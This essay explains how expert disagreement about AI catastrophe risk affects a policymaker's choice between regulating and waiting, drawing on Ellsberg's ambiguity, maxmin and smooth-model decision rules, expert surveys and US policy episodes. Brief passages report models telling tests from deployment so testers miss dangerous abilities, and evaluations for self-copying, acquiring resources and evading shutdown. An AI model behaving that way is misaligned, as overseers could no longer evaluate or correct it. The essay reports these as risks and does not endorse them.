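# How expert disagreement about AI risk shapes policymakers' choice between action and delay

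## The choice between acting and waiting

Governments deciding whether to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get expert risk estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports how likely a sceptical group and a worried group thought AI was to cause a catastrophe this century. At the start of the study, the sceptical group's median estimate was one in a thousand and the worried group's was one in four. A minister who hears these estimates from two experts, neither of whom can show the other to be wrong, still has to decide what to do with a draft bill.

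The minister can act, which means adopting a binding measure now, or wait, which means postponing any binding measure while AI development continues. Expert disagreement alone doesn't settle the choice, because people use it to argue for both options. Those who want to wait argue that a government should not legislate on a question that divides the experts. Those who want to act reply that a one-in-four chance of catastrophe is intolerable even if only one expert in two believes in it. Some other factor must determine which conclusion people draw from the disagreement, and a precise account of the minister's uncertainty and options will help identify it.

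### One urn, four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an urn contains 1,000 balls, some red and the rest black. Someone will draw one at random, and a red ball means catastrophe.

Suppose the minister has counted the balls and found 125 red ones. Nobody knows which ball will come out, but nobody disputes the odds either: they are one in eight. This is risk in the technical sense, uncertainty whose probabilities are known, as with a fair die. (In phrases such as "AI risk" the word has its everyday meaning of danger.)

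If nobody can count the balls in the urn, the minister is unsure about the odds as well as the draw, and that further uncertainty is called ambiguity. The word in this sense goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which tied it to the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" that a person has about the odds. Ellsberg's example used two urns of 100 balls, one with exactly 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins the prize, a preference now called ambiguity aversion.

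Two experts can leave the minister facing ambiguity in two ways. Under imprecision, they agree that the urn holds somewhere between 1 and 250 red balls. Under conflict, one says it holds exactly 1 and the other says exactly 250. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) formally defines imprecision as both experts reporting the same interval, from a low probability ℓ to a high probability h, and conflict as one reporting ℓ and the other h. For the minister, ℓ is 0.001 and h is 0.25. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example in which two weather forecasters either agree that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5, or one says 0.3 and the other says 0.5.

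Researchers use the word "ambiguity" in different ways. Smithson and colleagues use it only for a range that experts agree on and treat conflict separately, whereas Baillon and colleagues count both as ambiguity. The broader usage is closer to Ellsberg, who expected high ambiguity wherever information is "highly conflicting" or people's expectations differ widely.

A minister who simply took midpoints would treat the counted urn, the agreed range and the conflict between experts as the same. Halfway between 1 and 250 is 125.5 balls, so the estimate would be about one in eight in every case. But experts who agree on the range don't rule out one in eight, whereas experts who conflict both reject it. The sceptic thinks it is more than a hundred times too high, and the worried expert thinks the true figure is twice as high.

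Ellsberg also pointed out that ambiguity can stay high even when there is plenty of information, if the evidence and opinions conflict. His examples of ambiguous prospects included the results of research and development and the performance of a new President. Commissioning more studies may therefore leave a minister as unsure of the odds as before.

### What counts as acting

Measures that count as acting vary widely, but all of them bind somebody. A duty to report is among the lightest. An executive order from Joe Biden's presidency required the developers of the most capable models to share safety test results with the federal government. This may have burdened companies with paperwork and made them reveal secrets, but it was far less restrictive than requiring permission to release a model. Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that Donald Trump rescinded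 the order with a single signature within hours of returning to office, calling the requirement a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China.

Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. The main drawback is delay, since users go without the model and competitors catch up while officials review it. Recent American practice shows that it can be hard to tell what counts as licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up government review of advanced models, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Critics think the clause means little in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*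 (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that the administration has not published the framework.

That June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. It said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits of this sort could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. It is hard to say how reversible an unpublished regime is. Congress would not need to repeal a statute, but outsiders have no text that states when the limits end.

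The most restrictive option is a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place. Individuals who break the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. One drawback of a ban is losing whatever good the forbidden systems would have done. Congress could repeal the ban later, but that would not make up for the lost years or erase a technological lead that another country had taken in the meantime.

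These differences in cost determine how much the experts' disagreement matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units. On a plain expected-value calculation, a measure is worth adopting when its cost is less than 1,000 times the probability of catastrophe times the share of the danger it removes. The break-even probability is therefore the measure's cost divided by the product of 1,000 and the share removed.

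| Measure | Cost | Share of danger removed | Break-even probability | Expert at 1 in 1,000 | Expert at 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.01 | 2% | 1 in 2,000 | for | for |
| Licensing | 10 | 40% | 1 in 40 | against | for |
| Ban | 300 | 90% | 1 in 3 | against | against |

The two experts' estimates of the danger differ 250-fold, yet on these numbers they would give the minister the same advice about both the reporting duty and the ban. They would disagree only about licensing. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the break-even point for the ban would drop to one in thirty, and they would disagree about the ban too. (The table is not an argument against bans, since the worried expert may have human extinction in mind and there is no agreed way to value that.) The experts' disagreement affects the decision on a particular measure only if its break-even point lies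 between their two estimates, so the minister needs to check whether it does.

The calculation leaves out reversibility. A measure the government can drop next year is a smaller commitment than one it can't, even if both cost the same today.

### Postponing rules and postponing the technology

In debates about AI, "delay" can refer to two different decisions. A government can postpone rules while the technology continues to develop, which is waiting. It can also hold back the technology itself by pausing development or delaying deployment, which usually requires a binding rule. A government that pauses AI development is therefore acting, even if supporters describe the pause as slowing down.

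Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, delaying the technology to buy time for federal safeguards, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The moratorium would end only when Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Construction now continues if Congress is deadlocked, but under the bill a deadlock would keep it stopped.

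The Trump administration has mostly favoured postponing rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes opposition to AI regulation as central to the administration's agenda, on the ground that excessive rules slow innovation, but also lists case-by-case interventions in particular companies that fit poorly with that position. In June 2026, for instance, the federal government abruptly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, in an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The administration was therefore holding back the technology for those users while resisting general rules.

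Caution can lead a government either to act on AI or to wait. An official who distrusts untested regulation will want to wait, while one who distrusts untested machines will want to pause development and may cite the precautionary principle, the family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Both can sincerely claim to be refusing a gamble. To predict what a cautious official will do, we need to know whether that official sees the law or the technology as the gamble.

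### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

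Evidence arrives slowly partly because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Another reason is that developers know things outsiders don't, such as what data they trained on and what went wrong in internal tests. Independent researchers can't easily check by building a rival model, since a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models also change so quickly that a careful study of one year's models can be out of date by the time a minister reads it. At the start of 2025, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes; a year later, Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about half an hour.

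The risks of acting and of waiting vary from case to case. Entrenchment is a much stronger concern for a statute or a large new agency than for Biden's reporting duty, which ended when the presidency changed hands. The risk of waiting also depends on how a model is released. Bengio and colleagues single out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. If a government waits while a company upgrades a model on its own servers, it can still order changes later, but it permanently loses that option if someone publishes a dangerous model's weights in the meantime.

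The minister can sometimes learn by acting, though the choice as first presented assumes that learning requires waiting. A reporting duty, for example, directly addresses the gap between what developers know and what governments know. Several jurisdictions have created transparency and incident-reporting frameworks that may help in this way, although Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge. Not every measure produces evidence, since a ban on a type of system also prevents most of what anyone could have learned by observing it. Better evidence would also leave some obstacles in place, because companies under competitive pressure would still have reason to release early and many of the harms would still fall on other people.

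### How disagreement enters the decision

The experts' disagreement can affect the minister's choice in three ways. First, it can change the minister's estimate of the risk. A minister who had heard only the sceptic would plan for a chance of one in a thousand, but after averaging in the second expert's estimate would plan for about one in eight.

Expert disagreement can also change how a minister values the uncertainty, even if it doesn't change the minister's estimate of the risk. Two ministers may both settle on one in eight and still choose differently because one is more averse to unknown odds or to disagreement among advisers. In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009) criticize the usual procedure of merging experts' answers before deciding, arguing that the merged figure hides these attitudes.

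Expert disagreement can also give policymakers political cover. A minister who has already decided, perhaps with industry or the next election in mind, can quote whichever expert agrees with them. The disagreement then changes how the minister justifies the decision in public, but not their estimate of the risk or their attitude to uncertainty.

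## What experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Experts who give different probabilities of catastrophe may disagree about the facts, but they may also mean different things by "catastrophe" or find different kinds of argument convincing. More research would settle only some of these disputes. A minister who is thinking of waiting until the experts agree needs to know how much they disagree and why.

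### How far apart the estimates are

The estimates of one in a thousand and one in four come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptical and 11 worried participants try to persuade each other over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with proven forecasting skill, while the worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. They all estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

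Discussion barely changed the two groups' estimates of the risk. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%, even though the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

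The researchers picked people who disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't measure how widely expert opinion varies. Every sceptic had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the researchers expected everyone in the worried group to put existential catastrophe above 10%. The tournament had a broader sample, and its median AI expert gave extinction a 3% chance, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

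Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In the researchers' example, a sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and a worried participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, the worried participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, the worried participant would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighting the two outcomes by their likelihood, the researchers expected a gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before.

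This is discouraging for a minister who hopes that evidence will unite the advisers. Most of the expected convergence comes from nothing alarming happening, and alarming news would drive this particular pair further apart. But percentage points understate how much the news might affect sceptics. If testers found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and that tenfold increase could change the sceptic's advice on a cheap measure even while the gap in points stayed large.

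Larger surveys also show a wide spread. In 2023 the organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI has changed so much since 2023 that these answers are best treated as a record of what researchers thought then.

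Expert polls may still be influencing officials indirectly, through chatbots. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk suspects the answers partly reflect published polls of experts. An official who asks a chatbot about the risk will therefore probably get the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers.

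The most recent large panel gave higher figures, but for a much milder kind of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. The panel considered 24 types of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For 18 of them, its average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming that governments and companies added no further AI-specific safeguards. The highest published figure for the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the average probability stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

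"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, that slightly different definitions could push a risk across the 10% line, and that the line is only a reference level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, goes further, arguing that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable" and make mitigation mandatory. A minister should be wary of that step because the panel's 10% depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold for catastrophe, though the frameworks may well be right about how to treat a 10% risk.

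O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, deliberately avoided probabilities. In June and July 2024 they surveyed researchers who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked which one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of respondents gave answers about existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But their question doesn't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily answer "misinformation" because it is already happening.

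### Different meanings and different mechanisms

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ partly because they define the bad outcome differently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the odds of AI going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both, and neither phrase specifies how many people die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

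In the 2023 experiment, the gap between the two camps depended heavily on how the question defined catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the other camp, so the 250-fold gap fell to 32-fold. When they asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. The sceptics largely agreed that AI could go badly wrong, but expected it to take far longer. The 32-fold gap on the first question is still large, so definitions can't explain all of the disagreement.

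In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the rest of the explanation in what people say in public. They used several language models to break Lex Fridman podcast guests' statements about AI into individual premises, including unstated ones. They then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

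On existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, 11.1% about values, and the remaining 4% or so about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about a forecast (whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up) and about cause and effect (whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one). Facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

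Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Language models did the sorting, although human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments. The categories also leave out disputes over how far to trust a long argument, because they cover only definitions, facts, forecasts, causes and values.

Experts also disagree about what advanced AI would be like. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think we can always switch off a misbehaving system, and wanted advanced AI sooner. Those in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlap more than these descriptions suggest, since 77% of respondents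 agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks.

### Long arguments and standards of evidence

The case for catastrophe usually has several steps, and small differences at each step multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, such as someone building an AI far more capable than humans and that AI acquiring dangerous goals. An expert who gives each step a one-in-four chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand, while an expert who gives each step a three-in-four chance puts it at just under one in four. Their estimates differ threefold at each step and 243-fold overall, which is almost exactly the gap between the sceptics and the worried group.

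Many worried experts run the calculation the other way and ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival depends on five safeguards and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%. The arithmetic is sound in both directions. Which version someone uses depends on whether they regard survival or catastrophe as the default, which arithmetic can't establish.

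Many sceptics in the 2023 experiment distrusted long chains of reasoning, whatever probabilities went into them. They argued that the world is too complicated to follow a theory and that such arguments have often failed before. The worried participants replied that past rates of change are a poor guide to something as new as an AI more capable than humans. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, while the worried group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

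The sceptics and the worried group also disagreed about whose opinion counts as evidence. Of all the near-term developments that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about, the sceptics would have learned most from superforecasters becoming worried about AI. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from news that leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, had halved their own estimates of the risk. For the worried group, that news was the second most informative development.

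The kind of disagreement determines what a government can gain by waiting. If the experts mean different things by "catastrophe", the minister can define the outcome and ask them again next week. Disputes about facts or mechanisms take longer to settle, but testing and disclosure can narrow them, and forecasts eventually prove right or wrong. If the experts disagree about standards of evidence, they can draw different conclusions from the same new result, so a minister who waits for them to agree may wait indefinitely. An expert inquiry won't help much either if each camp believes only its own members. The minister then has to decide how much proof a measure needs, which is a political judgement outside both camps' expertise.

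### Who counts as an expert

A minister's choice of whom to ask can change the answer more than years of new evidence would. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a slightly adapted version of a question to which AI researchers had given 5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are more worried than most, and this audience was not a panel of experts. But self-selection probably affects the expert surveys too, to a lesser degree. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, as did 7.6% of those O’Donovan and colleagues invited.

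Each group that can claim expertise has an obvious weakness. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and nobody has a track record on questions that run to 2100. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied how people might lose control of them. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on. Safety researchers know this literature, but many presumably chose the field because they were already worried. Recruitment for studies can add to the problem. In the 2023 experiment, the search for worried participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

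Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with its concepts. Only 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the relationship is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Concern could also have led to the familiarity, since people who worry about a danger tend to read about it.

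Experiments give little support to the theory that experts disagree because some don't know the arguments about AI risk. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and their views hardly changed. A short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the sceptics in the 2023 experiment spent 80 hours on the subject and their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may well account for some of the spread among conference authors, many of whom have never encountered these arguments, but it doesn't explain why people who know the arguments well still reject them. Both sides also have gaps in their knowledge, since the safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning.

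### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think ministers shouldn't ask for these probabilities at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that probability suits randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, much better than ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the faces. AI catastrophe has no history of repeated events to calculate a rate from, so the uncertainty is mostly ignorance. If an expert says 0.25, policymakers can't tell from the number whether the expert has strong evidence or almost none. Lohn therefore wants them also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for such forecasts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

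Rosenberg and colleagues, who collect the estimates, concede that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over the long periods involved. Some of their own results also look fragile. They asked the worried participants how their estimates would change if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the participants treated this as one of the most alarming developments they were asked about, but after about an hour, the median participant expected it to lower their estimate of existential catastrophe. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

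The usual reply is that a minister who refuses to name a probability still has to decide about the bill, and that the decision implies one. In the previous section's illustrative cost-benefit calculation, a reporting duty was worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe was above 1 in 2,000, and licensing if it was above 1 in 40. A minister who accepts that calculation, adopts the reporting duty and rejects licensing is acting as if the probability is between those two thresholds. If the minister states the figure, other people can at least challenge it.

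This is a good argument that a government can't avoid the question by keeping quiet. It shows that the decision depends on some figure, but not that the experts' figures are accurate. The minister doesn't need a precise figure, because any probability within that fiftyfold range leads to the same two decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 experiment similarly argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so policy should be the same for either.

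The reply also assumes that the minister weighs costs against probabilities in the ordinary way, and many people don't when the odds are unknown. People who would rather bet on Ellsberg's half-red, half-black urn than on his urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins, act as if red and black each had less than an even chance of being drawn from the unknown urn. No single probability fits those choices, because the two chances must add up to one.

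## Ambiguity aversion and what it implies for policy

People who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn break a rule that most decision theorists consider common sense. Ellsberg illustrated the rule with another urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D, and every winning bet pays the same prize.

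| Bet | Wins on | Share of balls that win |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | exactly 1/3 |
| B | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to all |
| D | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often choose A over B and D over C. Each time, they take the bet whose odds they know. But no set of probabilities for red, black and yellow can produce both choices, because together they would require

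$$p_R > p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y.$$

Subtracting the chance of yellow from both sides of the second inequality leaves black more likely than red, which contradicts the first.

These players violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. A and B both lose on yellow. C and D are the same two bets except that both win on yellow, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. The statistician Leonard Savage made the principle one of his axioms of rational choice. He proved in 1954 that anyone who obeys all the axioms acts as if they assigned every event a definite probability and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are.

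Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, but most later experiments have confirmed the pattern. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti found ambiguity aversion among 80 climate negotiators. Ellsberg was most impressed by how people reacted when they reconsidered their choices in light of the axioms. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to keep violating them.

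A little evidence doesn't remove the preference either. Ellsberg reported that people who had drawn two or four sample balls from the unknown urn, split evenly between the two colours, were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. They would still pay much less for that bet than for one on the known urn.

### Three rules for a divided panel

A minister whose two experts disagree has a problem similar to that of Ellsberg's players, because each expert gives a probability and nobody knows which is right. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule for such situations. One of its motivating examples is a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success, and who has some view of how credible each expert is.

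Their rule is easiest to understand next to two older ones. For each option *a*, let *L<sub>i</sub>(a)* be the expected loss if expert *i* is right, including the cost of any measure the government adopts. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight the minister gives that expert, with the weights adding to one. For simplicity, suppose only the size of the loss matters, so maximising expected utility means minimising expected loss.

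A minister who follows Savage averages the experts' probabilities and chooses the option with the smallest expected loss:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i w_i\,L_i(a)$$

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a more cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decision maker works out the expected utility of each option under every probability on the table, notes the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. With losses, this means choosing the option with the mildest worst case:

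$$\text{minimise}\quad \max_i\,L_i(a)$$

Maxmin explains the choice of A over B and D over C in bets on the 90-ball urn. Bet A wins with probability 1/3, while B might have no chance of winning. D wins with probability 2/3, while C might win with probability only 1/3. Maxmin compares the bets by their lowest possible probability of winning, not by their worst outcome. All four bets can lose, so a player who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between them.

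The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues lies between these two rules. The decision maker keeps the weights but, before averaging, puts each expert's figure through a curve that makes bad figures count for more. With one convenient curve, the rule is:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha L_i(a)}$$

The number α measures ambiguity aversion. The rule approaches plain averaging as α approaches zero and maxmin as α grows without limit. Klibanoff and colleagues explain the idea with a decision maker who guesses that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. That guess is much less reliable than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the decision maker treats it with more caution.

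Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that a sceptical expert puts its probability at 0.001 and a worried expert puts it at 0.25. A proposed rule costs 5 units and halves the probability, whichever expert is right. The minister gives the sceptic a weight of 0.7 and the worried expert 0.3 (where such weights might come from is a separate problem), and α is 0.1. The last column of the table gives the smooth model's result in ordinary units, as the certain loss that the minister would find as bad as the option.

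| Option | Loss if the sceptic is right | Loss if the worried expert is right | Weighted average | Worst case | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 | 25 | 7.57 | 25 | about 14.7 |
| Act | 5.05 | 17.5 | 8.785 | 17.5 | about 10.6 |

Given the same evidence, the minister who averages will wait, while one who uses maxmin or this version of the smooth model will act. They differ only in their aversion to ambiguity. That aversion doesn't have to be extreme to change the decision, since a minister using the smooth model acts whenever α is above roughly 0.023.

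Averaging is sensitive to the weights. If the minister gave the worried expert a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average probability would rise to just above 10%, and averaging would favour acting too. So a minister who waits because of this calculation needs a reason to think 0.3 is a better weight than 0.4.

Maxmin doesn't require weights, but its result depends heavily on whom the minister puts on the panel. If the highest estimate is 25%, a maxmin minister would accept this rule at any cost up to 12.5. In the large survey of AI researchers that Kauk cites, about one respondent in twenty put the probability of catastrophe at 70% or more. Adding one of them to the panel would raise the acceptable cost to at least 35, no matter how many moderate experts the minister also consulted.

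A maxmin decision depends on the high risk estimates, which are also the ones experts agree on least. In Saeri and colleagues' panel, median severity scores clustered around "substantial", but members differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Klibanoff and colleagues object that maxmin doesn't separate what a decision-maker knows from their attitude to uncertainty. If one minister considers a wider range of probabilities than another, an observer can't tell whether that minister knows less or is more cautious.

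### When the cost is also in dispute

The example has so far assumed that everyone agrees what the rule would cost, but in practice people disagree about this too. Suppose one economist estimates the cost at 1 and another at 20. The worst case for acting is then a cost of 20 plus an expected loss of 12.5 from the remaining danger, or 32.5 in total. The worst case for waiting is still 25, so a maxmin minister who would otherwise have acted will wait, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI risk.

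Ambiguity aversion therefore favours whichever option has the milder worst case, which need not be regulation. A lobbyist who opposes the rule can change a maxmin minister's decision by producing a credible economist with a high estimate of the rule's cost. Producing another sceptic about the danger doesn't help, because the worried expert's estimate still sets the worst case for waiting.

The figure of 32.5 combines the worried expert's view of AI with the gloomy economist's view of the rule, but many people don't hold both views. Suppose the panel has only two members. One thinks AI is dangerous and the rule cheap, and the other thinks AI is fairly safe and the rule expensive. The first expects acting to cost 13.5 and the second expects it to cost 20.05. Both figures are below 25, so the maxmin minister acts after all. The decision depends on whether the minister keeps each adviser's opinions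 together or combines the most alarming view on each issue.

Under the smooth model, the dispute over cost has a less predictable effect. Suppose the minister's weighted average of the two cost estimates is 5, as before, and the weights are independent of those on the danger. With α at 0.05, waiting is better. With α at 0.1, acting is slightly better, at about 14.5 against 14.7 for waiting. With α at 0.2, waiting is better again, at about 19.1 against 20.0 for acting. So we can't tell which of two ministers is more likely to regulate if we know only which is more ambiguity averse.

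### What climate economists found

Climate economists have worked on the same problem using real estimates. Much depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and published studies give conflicting probability distributions for it. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) argue in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* that nobody can objectively combine these distributions or pick the best one. The studies use different models and statistical methods, and they aren't independent. Scientists have already used the historical temperature record to produce the estimates, so they can't reuse it to test which fits best.

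Millner and colleagues applied the smooth model to this conflict. They point out that an ambiguity-averse policymaker behaves as if giving more weight to the studies under which the chosen policy does badly. In the AI example, the same formula would raise the minister's weight on the worried expert from 0.3 to 0.84 under waiting and to 0.60 under acting. The minister would judge a small change from either policy as if using these adjusted weights.

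In a 2010 version of the paper, Millner and colleagues warn that greater ambiguity aversion can lead a policymaker to cut emissions either more or less. If cutting emissions helps most under the studies that predict the worst outcomes, it narrows the gap between the studies' forecasts of welfare, and an ambiguity-averse policymaker wants more of it. If it helps least under those studies, it widens the gap, and the policymaker wants less. Which case holds is, in their view, an empirical question.

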